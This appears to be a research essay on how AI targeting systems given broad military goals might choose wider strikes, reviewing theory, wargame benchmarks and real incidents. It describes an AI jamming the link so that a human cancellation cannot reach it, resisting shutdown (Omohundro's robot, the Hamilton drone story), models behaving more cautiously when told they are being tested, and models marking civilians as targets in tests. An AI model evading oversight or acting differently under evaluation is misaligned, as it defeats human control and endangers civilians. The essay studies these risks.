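Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction where two trains approach two switches, which allow four settings. A controller values three of the settings exactly as its owners do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains collide. It would pass any test that required agreement on three of the four settings, and then crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove a general version for worlds with finitely many states in which people regard no outcome as perfect. Any test that tolerates even one wrongly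 valued state can let through a system that will bring about the worst outcome under strong optimisation. The proof shows that such systems exist, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

The river example has the same structure. The score that counts only direct deaths is exactly right for the convoys and the bridges but makes the grid look like a better target than it is, so a system that maximises the score chooses the grid.

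### Overkill

Overkill can happen even if the score counts every death correctly. At a penalty of 0.0005 per death, striking the grid scores 0.935 with all seventy deaths included, while striking the bridges scores 0.927. The penalty is so small that four extra percentage points of success outweigh 64 extra deaths. A commander would probably call a 93 per cent chance good enough, but the objective sets no level short of certainty that counts as enough.

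A pure maximiser with enough munitions would carry out all three strikes, not just the one on the grid. If the strikes fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.20 × 0.07 × 0.03, or about 0.0004. That assumption is optimistic, because the same bad intelligence could spoil all of them. Under it, striking everything raises the chance of success from 97 per cent to 99.96 per cent and the death toll from 70 to 77. A truck could still slip across in the dark, so another strike would add a little to the expected success, and only the 48-hour limit would end the mission.

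*Instrumental Divergence*, a paper by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, uses decision theory to reach a related result. It finds that even if an agent's basic desires are random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that leave less to chance. This is a bias across many possible agents and does not predict what a particular one will do. Still, a wide strike often leaves less to chance, because the system has to find each convoy to attack it but can locate the grid on a map.

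Errors in the estimates make overkill worse. Nobody can know in advance whether a strike has a 93 or a 97 per cent chance of success. If a system ranks dozens of plans by uncertain estimates, the top plan is more likely than the others to have been overestimated, so the extra deaths it causes may bring no advantage.

### Obstacles, including the people who can stop the mission

After a strike on the grid, civilian engineers will try to repair it. Their work is an obstacle to a system whose goal is to keep the power off for 48 hours, and if its objective gives no weight to their deaths, the system has a reason to attack the engineers.

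A person who can cancel the mission may also be an obstacle to the system's goal. Suppose headquarters would allow a strike on the bridges but cancel a strike on the grid half of the time. If the system cannot affect that decision, the grid strike's chance of success falls from 0.97 to about 0.49, and the system chooses the bridges. If it can jam the radio link, it can block the cancellation and restore the chance to 0.97. Human control therefore makes the system's choice safer only as long as the system cannot interfere with it. The system would interfere only if it could also predict the cancellation and its objective gave it no credit for obeying.

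Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made this argument long before today's models, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so stopping anyone who tries to unplug it serves its goal. Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the robot would become a killer because nothing in its goal counts against murder. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, and includes acquiring resources among them. Systems that maximise expected utility have these drives "unless something explicitly contradicts them". In a 2008 lecture, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) also said that a sufficiently powerful system would treat barriers to modifying itself as problems to solve.

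The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help with nearly any final goal. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a system care about the engineers.

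*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves part of this. It represents the world as a finite set of states and a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state. Shutdown is a state that the agent cannot leave. In a simplified case, the agent can settle in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and each has a different reward. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will settle in the state with the highest reward. Across all the ways of assigning the four rewards to the four states, shutdown has the highest in only a quarter. With a thousand such states, the fraction falls to one in a thousand, so in this simplified case the agent avoids shutdown under most goals.

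The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally and that the environment has certain symmetries. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that designers usually try to choose good rewards. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour.

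Thorstad objects to this counting argument because an agent maximises the rewards it has, and how it would behave if someone shuffled them is little evidence of what it will do. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do things like count sheep. By the same theorem, most goals would then favour entering Dreamland. If that conclusion is absurd because the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

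This objection seems right about arbitrary goals. Weapons provide another reason for caution, because a loitering munition succeeds by destroying itself, which makes its goal an exception to what "most" goals favour. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent would prefer a grid to a bridge. The case of the jammed radio link is a better basis for concern, because it depends on one specified goal and a few stated conditions that engineers can check for in a real system.

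### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was responsible for AI testing and operations in the US Air Force, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. The drone gained points for destroying sites, but a human operator had the final say over each strike. In the story, when the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

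The Society published a summary, and newspapers around the world reported the simulation as a real event. Within days the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton told the Society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, although he considered the outcome plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved, in simulation or in flight. But it clearly illustrates the argument about obstacles, and it follows the same logic as Omohundro's chess robot. The destroyed tower also illustrates why penalising one harmful act may only lead the system to another with the same effect.

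The scenario in the thought experiment could happen only under three conditions. The drone would have to be allowed to fire whenever nobody had said "no", the simulation would have to include the operator and the tower as things the drone could hit, and the drone would have to learn that destroying them would stop the refusals. Engineers can avoid the first condition by designing the weapon to need a "yes" before each strike. Killing the operator would then leave the drone unable to attack anything.

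### Don't real weapons just match target profiles?

This objection is largely correct for the autonomous weapons now in service. A radar-hunting munition strikes whatever matches its target profile and does not compare plans.

The arguments above apply to planning tools such as Thunderforge, which can shape the target list before anyone launches a weapon. Such software does not need to be very intelligent or to want anything. Even a spreadsheet that ranks three plans by their chance of success will put the grid first. Only the argument about obstacles requires a system that can model its controllers, which makes it the most speculative of the four.

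Weapon designers also have good reasons to build systems that maximise a score. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, asks what goal the control system of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, should have. Each interception takes two missiles at $50,000 apiece, and many of the incoming rockets are cheap, inaccurate and likely to land in empty fields, so the system must weigh each rocket's expected harm against the cost of stopping it. That calculation includes civilians because Iron Dome exists to protect them. An offensive system's purpose doesn't require counting the civilians near its targets, so its designers have to add them to the goal deliberately.

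### Haven't trained models absorbed human norms?

Thorstad argues that it is out of date to assume, as many stories about disastrous goals do, that a machine takes its instructions literally. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and understand a good deal about what people would find acceptable. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

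This is a serious objection to the simplest form of the argument. According to Amodei and colleagues, designers usually mean something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". A model that supplies those constraints itself would not knock over the vase, and it might well warn a commander about the hospitals on the grid.

Still, the conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence about targeting. Thorstad named the atrocity in the question, which made it easy to refuse. A planning system has to identify the harm itself, perhaps from a table with no column for indirect deaths. Different norms also apply in war. A model that rejected every plan likely to kill a civilian would be of little use to a targeting staff, so its developers have to get it to accept some deaths and reject others. Even a model that knows excessive harm is wrong may not know that sixty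 people will die in the blackout. Simulated conflicts test more directly what models choose when they must act.

Thorstad mainly argues against a much larger claim, that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help most people reach their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about others and about the law. Similarly, in the river example, destroying the grid would help the mission, but whether the system does it depends on what else it gives weight to. A planner can make this mistake without any interest in world domination, so Thorstad's argument doesn't refute much of the smaller claim, that a system with a broad goal may choose wider strikes than its commander wants.

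### Human planners chose the grid too

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition's human planners had a broad goal, to paralyse Iraq's leadership and armed forces, and they chose the country's electricity system as a target. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned, the attacks made about 88 per cent of Iraq's generating capacity unavailable. Water pumping and sewage treatment failed along with the power. Researchers still disagree about how many people died as a result, partly because sanctions and the uprisings after the war also damaged public health.

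The bombs mostly hit what their crews had aimed at. Senior officers told the Washington Post in June 1991 that the worst civilian suffering came from accurate strikes on power plants, refineries and transport. Some planners said that part of the damage was meant to give the coalition leverage over Iraq after the war. They saw the hardship as useful to their objective rather than as a side effect.

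People given a broad goal can also choose wide strikes, so replacing the software with a staff of officers would not make the goal safe. The comparison with 1991 strengthens the argument that the breadth of the goal is itself a cause of the harm. It also weakens any claim that an automated planner would do worse than people in the same position, since 1991 offers no evidence that it would.

But the human process included some restraint. Planners tried to steer crews towards switching yards and away from the generator halls, which take much longer to rebuild, although crews bombed many of the halls anyway. Critics could also ask the officers afterwards what they had intended. When American forces invaded Iraq in 2003, they largely left its power stations alone. A planning program with the same objective and scores would have put the grid at the top of its list again, unless someone had changed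 what it counted.

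## Do AI models choose civilian and infrastructure targets in simulations?

In simulated wars, language models regularly strike dual-use infrastructure and, less often, purely civilian places. They will choose such targets without an explicit order, but researchers have not yet tested whether broad goals are the cause.

### Six nations at war

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models control eight nations in a simulated crisis and scored how far each model escalated. Some models escalated more readily than others, but the scoring did not cover whether their targets were lawful. Drinkall adapted the code to test this in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025).

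Each of Drinkall's simulations begins when an invented country, Oceana, launches a surprise attack on its neighbour, Eastland. The four other nations include a powerful friend of Eastland and a would-be mediator. One model plays all six nations. On each of 14 turns, every nation picks up to three actions from a list of 30, and all the chosen actions take effect at the same time. A language model then summarises the consequences, and the nations read this summary before the next turn. Fifteen of the actions are strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. The rest include patrols, sanctions and peace talks.

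Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation, summed across all six nations. The dual-use target rate is the same average for dual-use objects. To measure severity, Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty value, an estimate of how many civilians a strike on it would kill, and averaged these values over the strikes the models chose.

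| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value, turns 1 to 4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty value, turns 10 to 14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The models differed in how often they attacked civilians, although in the number of strikes only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is statistically reliable. They hardly differed on dual-use infrastructure, which all three attacked about 15 to 17 times per simulation. A simulation allows 252 actions apart from messages, and a player that used all of them and chose at random from the list would make a little over 40 strikes in each category. Compared with that player, the models strongly avoided civilian targets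 and avoided infrastructure much less.

The region where Drinkall set the war made no clear difference to strikes on civilian targets. But Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 attacked dual-use objects more often in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea, in otherwise identical scenarios.

Across all three models, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Much of the increase seems to come from attacks on civilians. At least one nation struck a civilian target in 2.5 per cent of early turns and 25.3 per cent of late ones. For LLaMA-3.1, the late figure was 47.3 per cent. Retaliation between nations could explain the rise, as could models' tendency to compound earlier mistakes over a long exchange. Retaliation would matter less for a planning tool that works for one side, but compounding mistakes could affect any tool that revises its plan daily.

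### What the casualty values leave out

The values range from 5 for a bridge and 10 for an electric power facility to 210 for a hospital and 221 for a residential city. They are modeled on a figure that American forces have used to decide which strikes need senior approval. To set each value, Drinkall searched a database of conflict deaths from 2015 to 2024, selected the three deadliest clear examples of that kind of attack and averaged the civilian deaths. For power facilities, the examples are attacks in Sudan, Syria and Ukraine that killed 18, 8 and 5 civilians.

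The benchmark's values count only deaths in the attacks themselves, not those of people who die weeks later because a hospital has lost power. It therefore gives a power facility a value of 10, a third of the railway station's 30. In the earlier river example, which used invented numbers, striking the grid killed ten people directly and sixty through the blackout. Counting both would give the power facility a value of 70, higher than the lowest value for a purely civilian target, which is 64. Drinkall presents the values only as relative indicators of harm, but leaving out indirect deaths distorts how targets rank against each other.

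The menu descriptions the models read contained no casualty values either. The description of striking a refugee camp included a warning of "extensive civilian harm", but the one for striking a power facility listed only outages and effects on nearby bases. The rise from 16.5 to 27.7 therefore shows that the models moved towards deadlier kinds of target, but not that they estimated the deaths and found them acceptable.

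### Refusing an order and choosing a target

Models do much better when asked outright to help with a war crime. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 requests that openly break the customary law of armed conflict, such as asking how to terrorise a population into submission, and sent each to eight models as a single message. Refusal rates ranged from 88.8 per cent for Mistral Large to 100 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o refused all but four requests.

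Yet GPT-4o attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because six nations over 14 turns make 84 decisions per simulation. An average of 1.5 civilian strikes per simulation therefore means that at most about 2 per cent of decisions included one. A model that rarely fails in tests of single requests can still attack civilians during a long campaign.

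Tests like this one do not cover strikes on dual-use infrastructure, which GPT-4o made at a rate of one for every five decisions, because there is no obviously criminal order to refuse. An order to disrupt enemy logistics is lawful, and a military would want its software to accept it. The harm depends on which targets the model then proposes. To choose well, it has to identify that a substation supplies a hospital, check whether another target would bring a similar advantage, and pick the one that endangers fewer civilians.

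*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls the refusal rates encouraging but fragile, and warns that they may not hold when a model works over many turns or with high autonomy. Knowing the law also doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it correctly. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of military rules, includes a multiple-choice question about a strike that will probably kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer restates the proportionality rule. The question supplies the number of deaths, which a planner would have to estimate.

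### Tests of newer models

All three of Drinkall's models are now well behind the frontier. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that were current early this year. Its 136 scenarios are based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Some involve dual-use infrastructure, or military objectives next to protected buildings. The models recommended a course of action, and three language models graded the answers using checklists that military law experts wrote.

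Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 per cent of the cases where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31 to 38.5 per cent. When the researchers compressed the weakest of them to save memory, its score fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. The small models' results matter for weapons that have to work without a radio link, because these weapons can use only a model that fits on board.

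The models that complied most also named the relevant constraints most often, and Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from not recognising a constraint. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. Refusal rates did not reliably predict compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1 per cent. The two best-scoring models also served as judges, so the small gap between their scores means little, but the gap between the large and small models is too wide for their judging to explain.

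Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested the newest models in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) by asking them to mark targets in drone and satellite images. The models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. One set of satellite images showed a school next to a military complex in Minab, Iran, which an American strike hit in February 2026.

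According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 marked a school in Iran as a military target in 69 per cent of 32 trials, while three OpenAI models never did. When the testers presented the task as a game, the OpenAI models marked the school in 28 to 41 per cent of trials. The models may have failed to recognise the school, so these results are evidence about misidentification and weak safeguards more than about broad goals.

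In another of Vals AI's tests, models surveyed a battlefield through a drone's camera and reported whether they could see people. A strike followed each positive report, and the model then saw an image of the aftermath. Most models continued after seeing casualties. In one version of the test, the model also decided where to send the drone next. GPT-6 Astra sent it to all 30 locations and saw an aftermath image after 20 of its reports. Even in this version, the model's task was narrow, and Vals AI did not ask it to decide on strikes. Narrowing a model's job therefore offers little protection if the rest of the system turns its reports into strikes. Vals AI did not measure the models' accuracy or their compliance with the law.

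A model given a narrow task can largely avoid civilian targets. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) ran simulations in which language models directed drones defending a perimeter, with birds and civilian drones among the intruders. As commander, GPT-6.1 Sol sent a defender after one of these harmless objects in only 2 of the 361 decision rounds in which it saw any. But chasing a harmless object wastes a defender, so sparing bystanders also helped the model achieve its goal. Hitting a civilian object can help achieve a broad objective such as disrupting logistics.

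*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) examines how models weigh success against civilian harm. Twenty recent models played a leader deciding whether to start a war to change another government's policy. The prompt described five factors as low or high, including the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, and the models rated their willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. The probability of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. Raising it from low to high changed the average rating by 1.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for the number of civilian victims.

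Chupilkin then added one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness to start the war fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Civilian victims became the largest factor for 12 models, mainly because success lost influence, while the weight on civilian victims barely changed. Starting a war is a different decision from choosing a target, and a "high" number of civilian victims could mean a hundred or a million. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who certifies targeting software, because a model that recognises a test may look more cautious than it will be in use.

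### How far the results carry over to real planning

Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because about half the options on their menu were strikes. The menu probably inflates the count of civilian strikes in particular, since a planner working from a map would have to think of bombing a refugee camp before proposing it. The menu also omits more limited attacks. A nation can attack a power facility or leave it alone, but it cannot cut only the line that feeds a radar, even though the law may require that narrower attack.

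The models also play whole governments, whose profiles give them motives that software assisting a staff officer would not need. Oceana's profile describes military dominance as "the clearest path to regional security". Prompts in other wargames encourage the use of force more strongly. In one scenario from Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a simulation of nuclear crises, defeat means the destruction of the player's political system, and the prompt includes the statement that "all options must be considered". *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain Payne's models. It is hard to tell how much of this lack of restraint came from the models and how much from the wording of the prompts.

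The same review of earlier work cites Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changes what models decide. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame with AI players in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* and say in the title that the answer is still unknown.

Drinkall's prompt instructs the models to treat their decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives and infrastructure, but it doesn't include the law or any rules of engagement, the orders that set out when soldiers may use force. The results therefore show what these models do by default, whereas a military user would normally add rules. Those rules might help a good deal, particularly if most violations happen because the models overlook a constraint.

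There is also no human baseline, because Drinkall did not give the scenarios to officers. Human planners attack power grids too, as they did in the Gulf War. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people, in a wargame between the United States and China. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six newer models the same briefings and options as groups of students, but the players chose national policies, and students are a weak stand-in for a targeting staff.

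Testing a model alone leaves out the people who use it. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that evaluations should cover the whole system, including the data, the interface, the chain of command and the speed at which people must decide. A model that does acceptably in a static test may do harm when an officer has seconds to check each of its suggestions. Testing the model alone can also overstate the harm, since careful staff would presumably remove a refugee camp from the target list. They are more likely to approve a power station, because it looks like a reasonable target.

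### The missing experiment

No published study seems to vary how broad the objective is and count what the model then strikes. All the nations in Drinkall's simulations have broad aims, and the leader in Chupilkin's always has the same aim. Several studies add rules, but for other purposes.

*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) comes closest to testing scope constraints. Its rules forbid a model guarding a checkpoint from pursuing people beyond the perimeter without authorisation, and allow it only to observe and report if civilians may be present. But guarding a checkpoint is already a narrow task. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos et al., 2026) puts an external monitor between a military staff agent and the systems it acts on. Four in five of the episodes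 with a refusal still ended in a compliant outcome. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) studies escalation, not whether models target infrastructure such as bridges or power stations.

A direct test would keep the war the same and change only the order given to the model. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses this kind of design for another question. It gives nine models an identical history, asks each for one decision, and changes only the language of the prompt. In a targeting test, the model could act as a planning staff with a map of roads, depots, power lines and hospitals. Different runs would order it to destroy a named fuel depot, strike military fuel trucks in one sector, stop supplies crossing a river for 48 hours, or simply disrupt enemy logistics.

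The model would propose its own targets instead of choosing from a menu. A simulation of the power and water networks would count deaths from a blackout as well as from the explosions. Researchers could then repeat each order with a limit added, either a boundary, a cap on strikes or a list of permitted targets, and measure how many deaths each limit prevents and how often it causes the mission to fail.

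The map should also come in two versions, one where a blackout stops the supplies and one where the enemy has generators and a blackout achieves almost nothing. A model that reasons from its goal should attack the grid far more often when a blackout stops the supplies. If it attacks equally often on both maps, instrumental reasoning explains little of its behaviour, and it may instead be imitating the many accounts of war in its training data. Giving officers the same orders would provide a human baseline, and adding Chupilkin's sentence to some runs would show whether the model behaves better when told about the test.

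Such an experiment needs more runs than Drinkall had. It takes about 100 runs per condition to distinguish a model that attacks civilians in a sixth of simulations from one that does so in a third, by the usual standard of an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. With 30 runs per model, Drinkall could not reliably separate GPT-4o from Gemini-2.5. Testing four orders on two maps would take about 800 runs per model, and every added limit would require more.

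## What has caused civilian harm from autonomous weapons and AI targeting so far?

Investigators, officials and journalists mostly blame the known civilian harm on misidentification, outdated data and limits that people set too loosely. No public case shows a deployed system choosing a wide strike because it served a broad goal. Some known cases of harm involve weapons that select their own targets, but the two with the most civilian deaths, in Gaza and Iran, involve decision-support systems.

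### Patriot: a target profile that was too wide

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, can fire automatically or wait for its crew to approve each launch. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. No civilians died, but official inquiries explained the causes of these shootdowns in more detail than anyone has for most later cases.

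On 23 March a Patriot unit in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria were broad enough to cover the many such missiles available worldwide, and the board concluded that they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the Patriot unit lacked some of the codes for recognising friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

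On 2 April another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the software showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers readied while the system was in automatic mode, so it fired without a separate order.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, so even a very low error rate was likely to result in someone being hit. In both incidents, a weapon with the narrow job of shooting down missiles misidentified its target.

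### Libya: what the UN panel did not establish

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small drone that dives on its target and explodes. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the UN-recognised government had "hunted down" convoys and retreating fighters the year before, using armed drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Many news outlets reported this as possibly the first time a machine had killed a person without a human making the decision.

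The panel described what the weapons could do, but did not show that any Kargu-2 was selecting its own targets during a particular attack, and it identified nobody killed by one. STM's chief executive said the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The reported targets were also fighters and their supplies, so the episode is not a documented case of civilian harm.

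### Russia and Ukraine: which drones choose their own targets?

With most of the drones that both sides describe as AI-guided, a pilot picks the target on a screen, and software then steers the drone through the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Because a person selects the target, these drones are not autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition.

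A few drones may select and attack targets without human oversight. The Ukrainian developer of the Saker Scout told New Scientist in 2023 that the drone had attacked vehicles this way on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian drone called the V2U uses AI to search for and select targets by itself. Neither source is independent, since the developer sells the Saker Scout and Ukraine is at war with Russia. Neither claim shows in which strikes, if any, the software selected the target.

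Some developers are wary of taking the pilot out of targeting. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian developer, Matviyuk, who finds that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. A weapon with such poor recognition wastes munitions even when it harms no civilians, so armies have a practical reason to keep a pilot involved.

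Having a human pilot does not by itself protect civilians. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators around the city of Kherson had attacked civilians they could see on camera, and that these attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. The operators chose their targets deliberately, so limits on what a machine may select would not have prevented the deaths.

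### Lavender: loose limits on a long list

Lavender is Israeli decision-support software, and people carry out any strikes based on its output. The main account of it is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Officers decided what score made a person a target. At its peak the system had marked as many as 37,000 people.

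The officers told Abraham that a sample check had found errors in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer typically spent 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. In the first weeks of the war, the army reportedly accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single junior militant. A separate tool sent an alert when a marked man entered his family's home, where the army often bombed him at night.

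The Israeli army denies using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that analysts check each target independently, and that the army assesses proportionality for each strike. However, the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* lists Lavender among systems that generate target recommendations. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 described an order issued on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike.

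If the officers' account is right, misidentification explains only part of the harm. An error rate of 10 per cent across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, although the army did not attack everyone on the list. But strikes under a rule that allows 15 civilian deaths each can kill far more people, even when every militant is correctly identified. Lavender supplied names faster than the staff could check them, but commanders chose the limit on civilian deaths, the score threshold and the practice of bombing homes.

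### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. Iranian state media first gave higher figures, and in April a local prosecutor put the total at 156.

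The school was on the same block as a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, in a building that had once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating them had gone up sometime between 2013 and 2016. The images also showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Airwars cites a Reuters investigation that found dozens of photographs of the pupils online.

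The missile evidence points to the United States, the only country in the war known to have Tomahawk cruise missiles. People briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told the Times in March that American forces were responsible and had made a targeting mistake. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied data that labelled the school a military target, and officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had used that data to create the target coordinates. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites a person who said the building was an approved target, listed as a factory.

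Later reports explain why nobody corrected the record. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says senior commanders bypassed database warnings that information about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets, and that it directly contributed to the strike. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but this information never reached the target database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school.

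These accounts come largely from anonymous officials, some of whom work for institutions that share the blame. But the accounts are consistent with each other, and satellite images independently confirm their central claim, that the building had visibly stopped being part of the base years earlier. The best-supported causes are outdated data and a human decision to ignore the warnings about it.

### What part did Maven and Claude play?

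The Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence in one display and helps staff plan strikes. At the time of the strike on the school, Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The missiles that hit the school were Tomahawks, which fly to coordinates that people have approved.

Maven had a large part in the campaign. The Washington Post reported that it suggested targets, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance. At a conference in March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it also identified the unit best placed to strike and generated courses of action, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds.

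None of this shows that Maven proposed the school as a target. Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that Claude helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers but does not create targets directly. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the site would have been a deliberate target, selected in advance from a list the United States had compiled over decades. On this account, human analysts missed the changes in the images, and other reviewers then had little reason to doubt the entry.

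Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. Software that compared the target list with public maps might well have caught the mistake. But in the Vals AI tests of image recognition, one leading model usually marked this school as a military target.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that other press reports mention over-reliance on AI. The two explanations can both be partly right. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. Even if Maven had no part in creating the false record, it might have left people less time to question it. The Post's sources thought that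 some older targets had missed an updated review because of the speed and scale of the operation.

Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment to the Post in March. Palantir has since said that there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). Both companies have an interest in avoiding blame. Amodei's statement suggests that a developer may not be able to find out what its own model did on a classified network.

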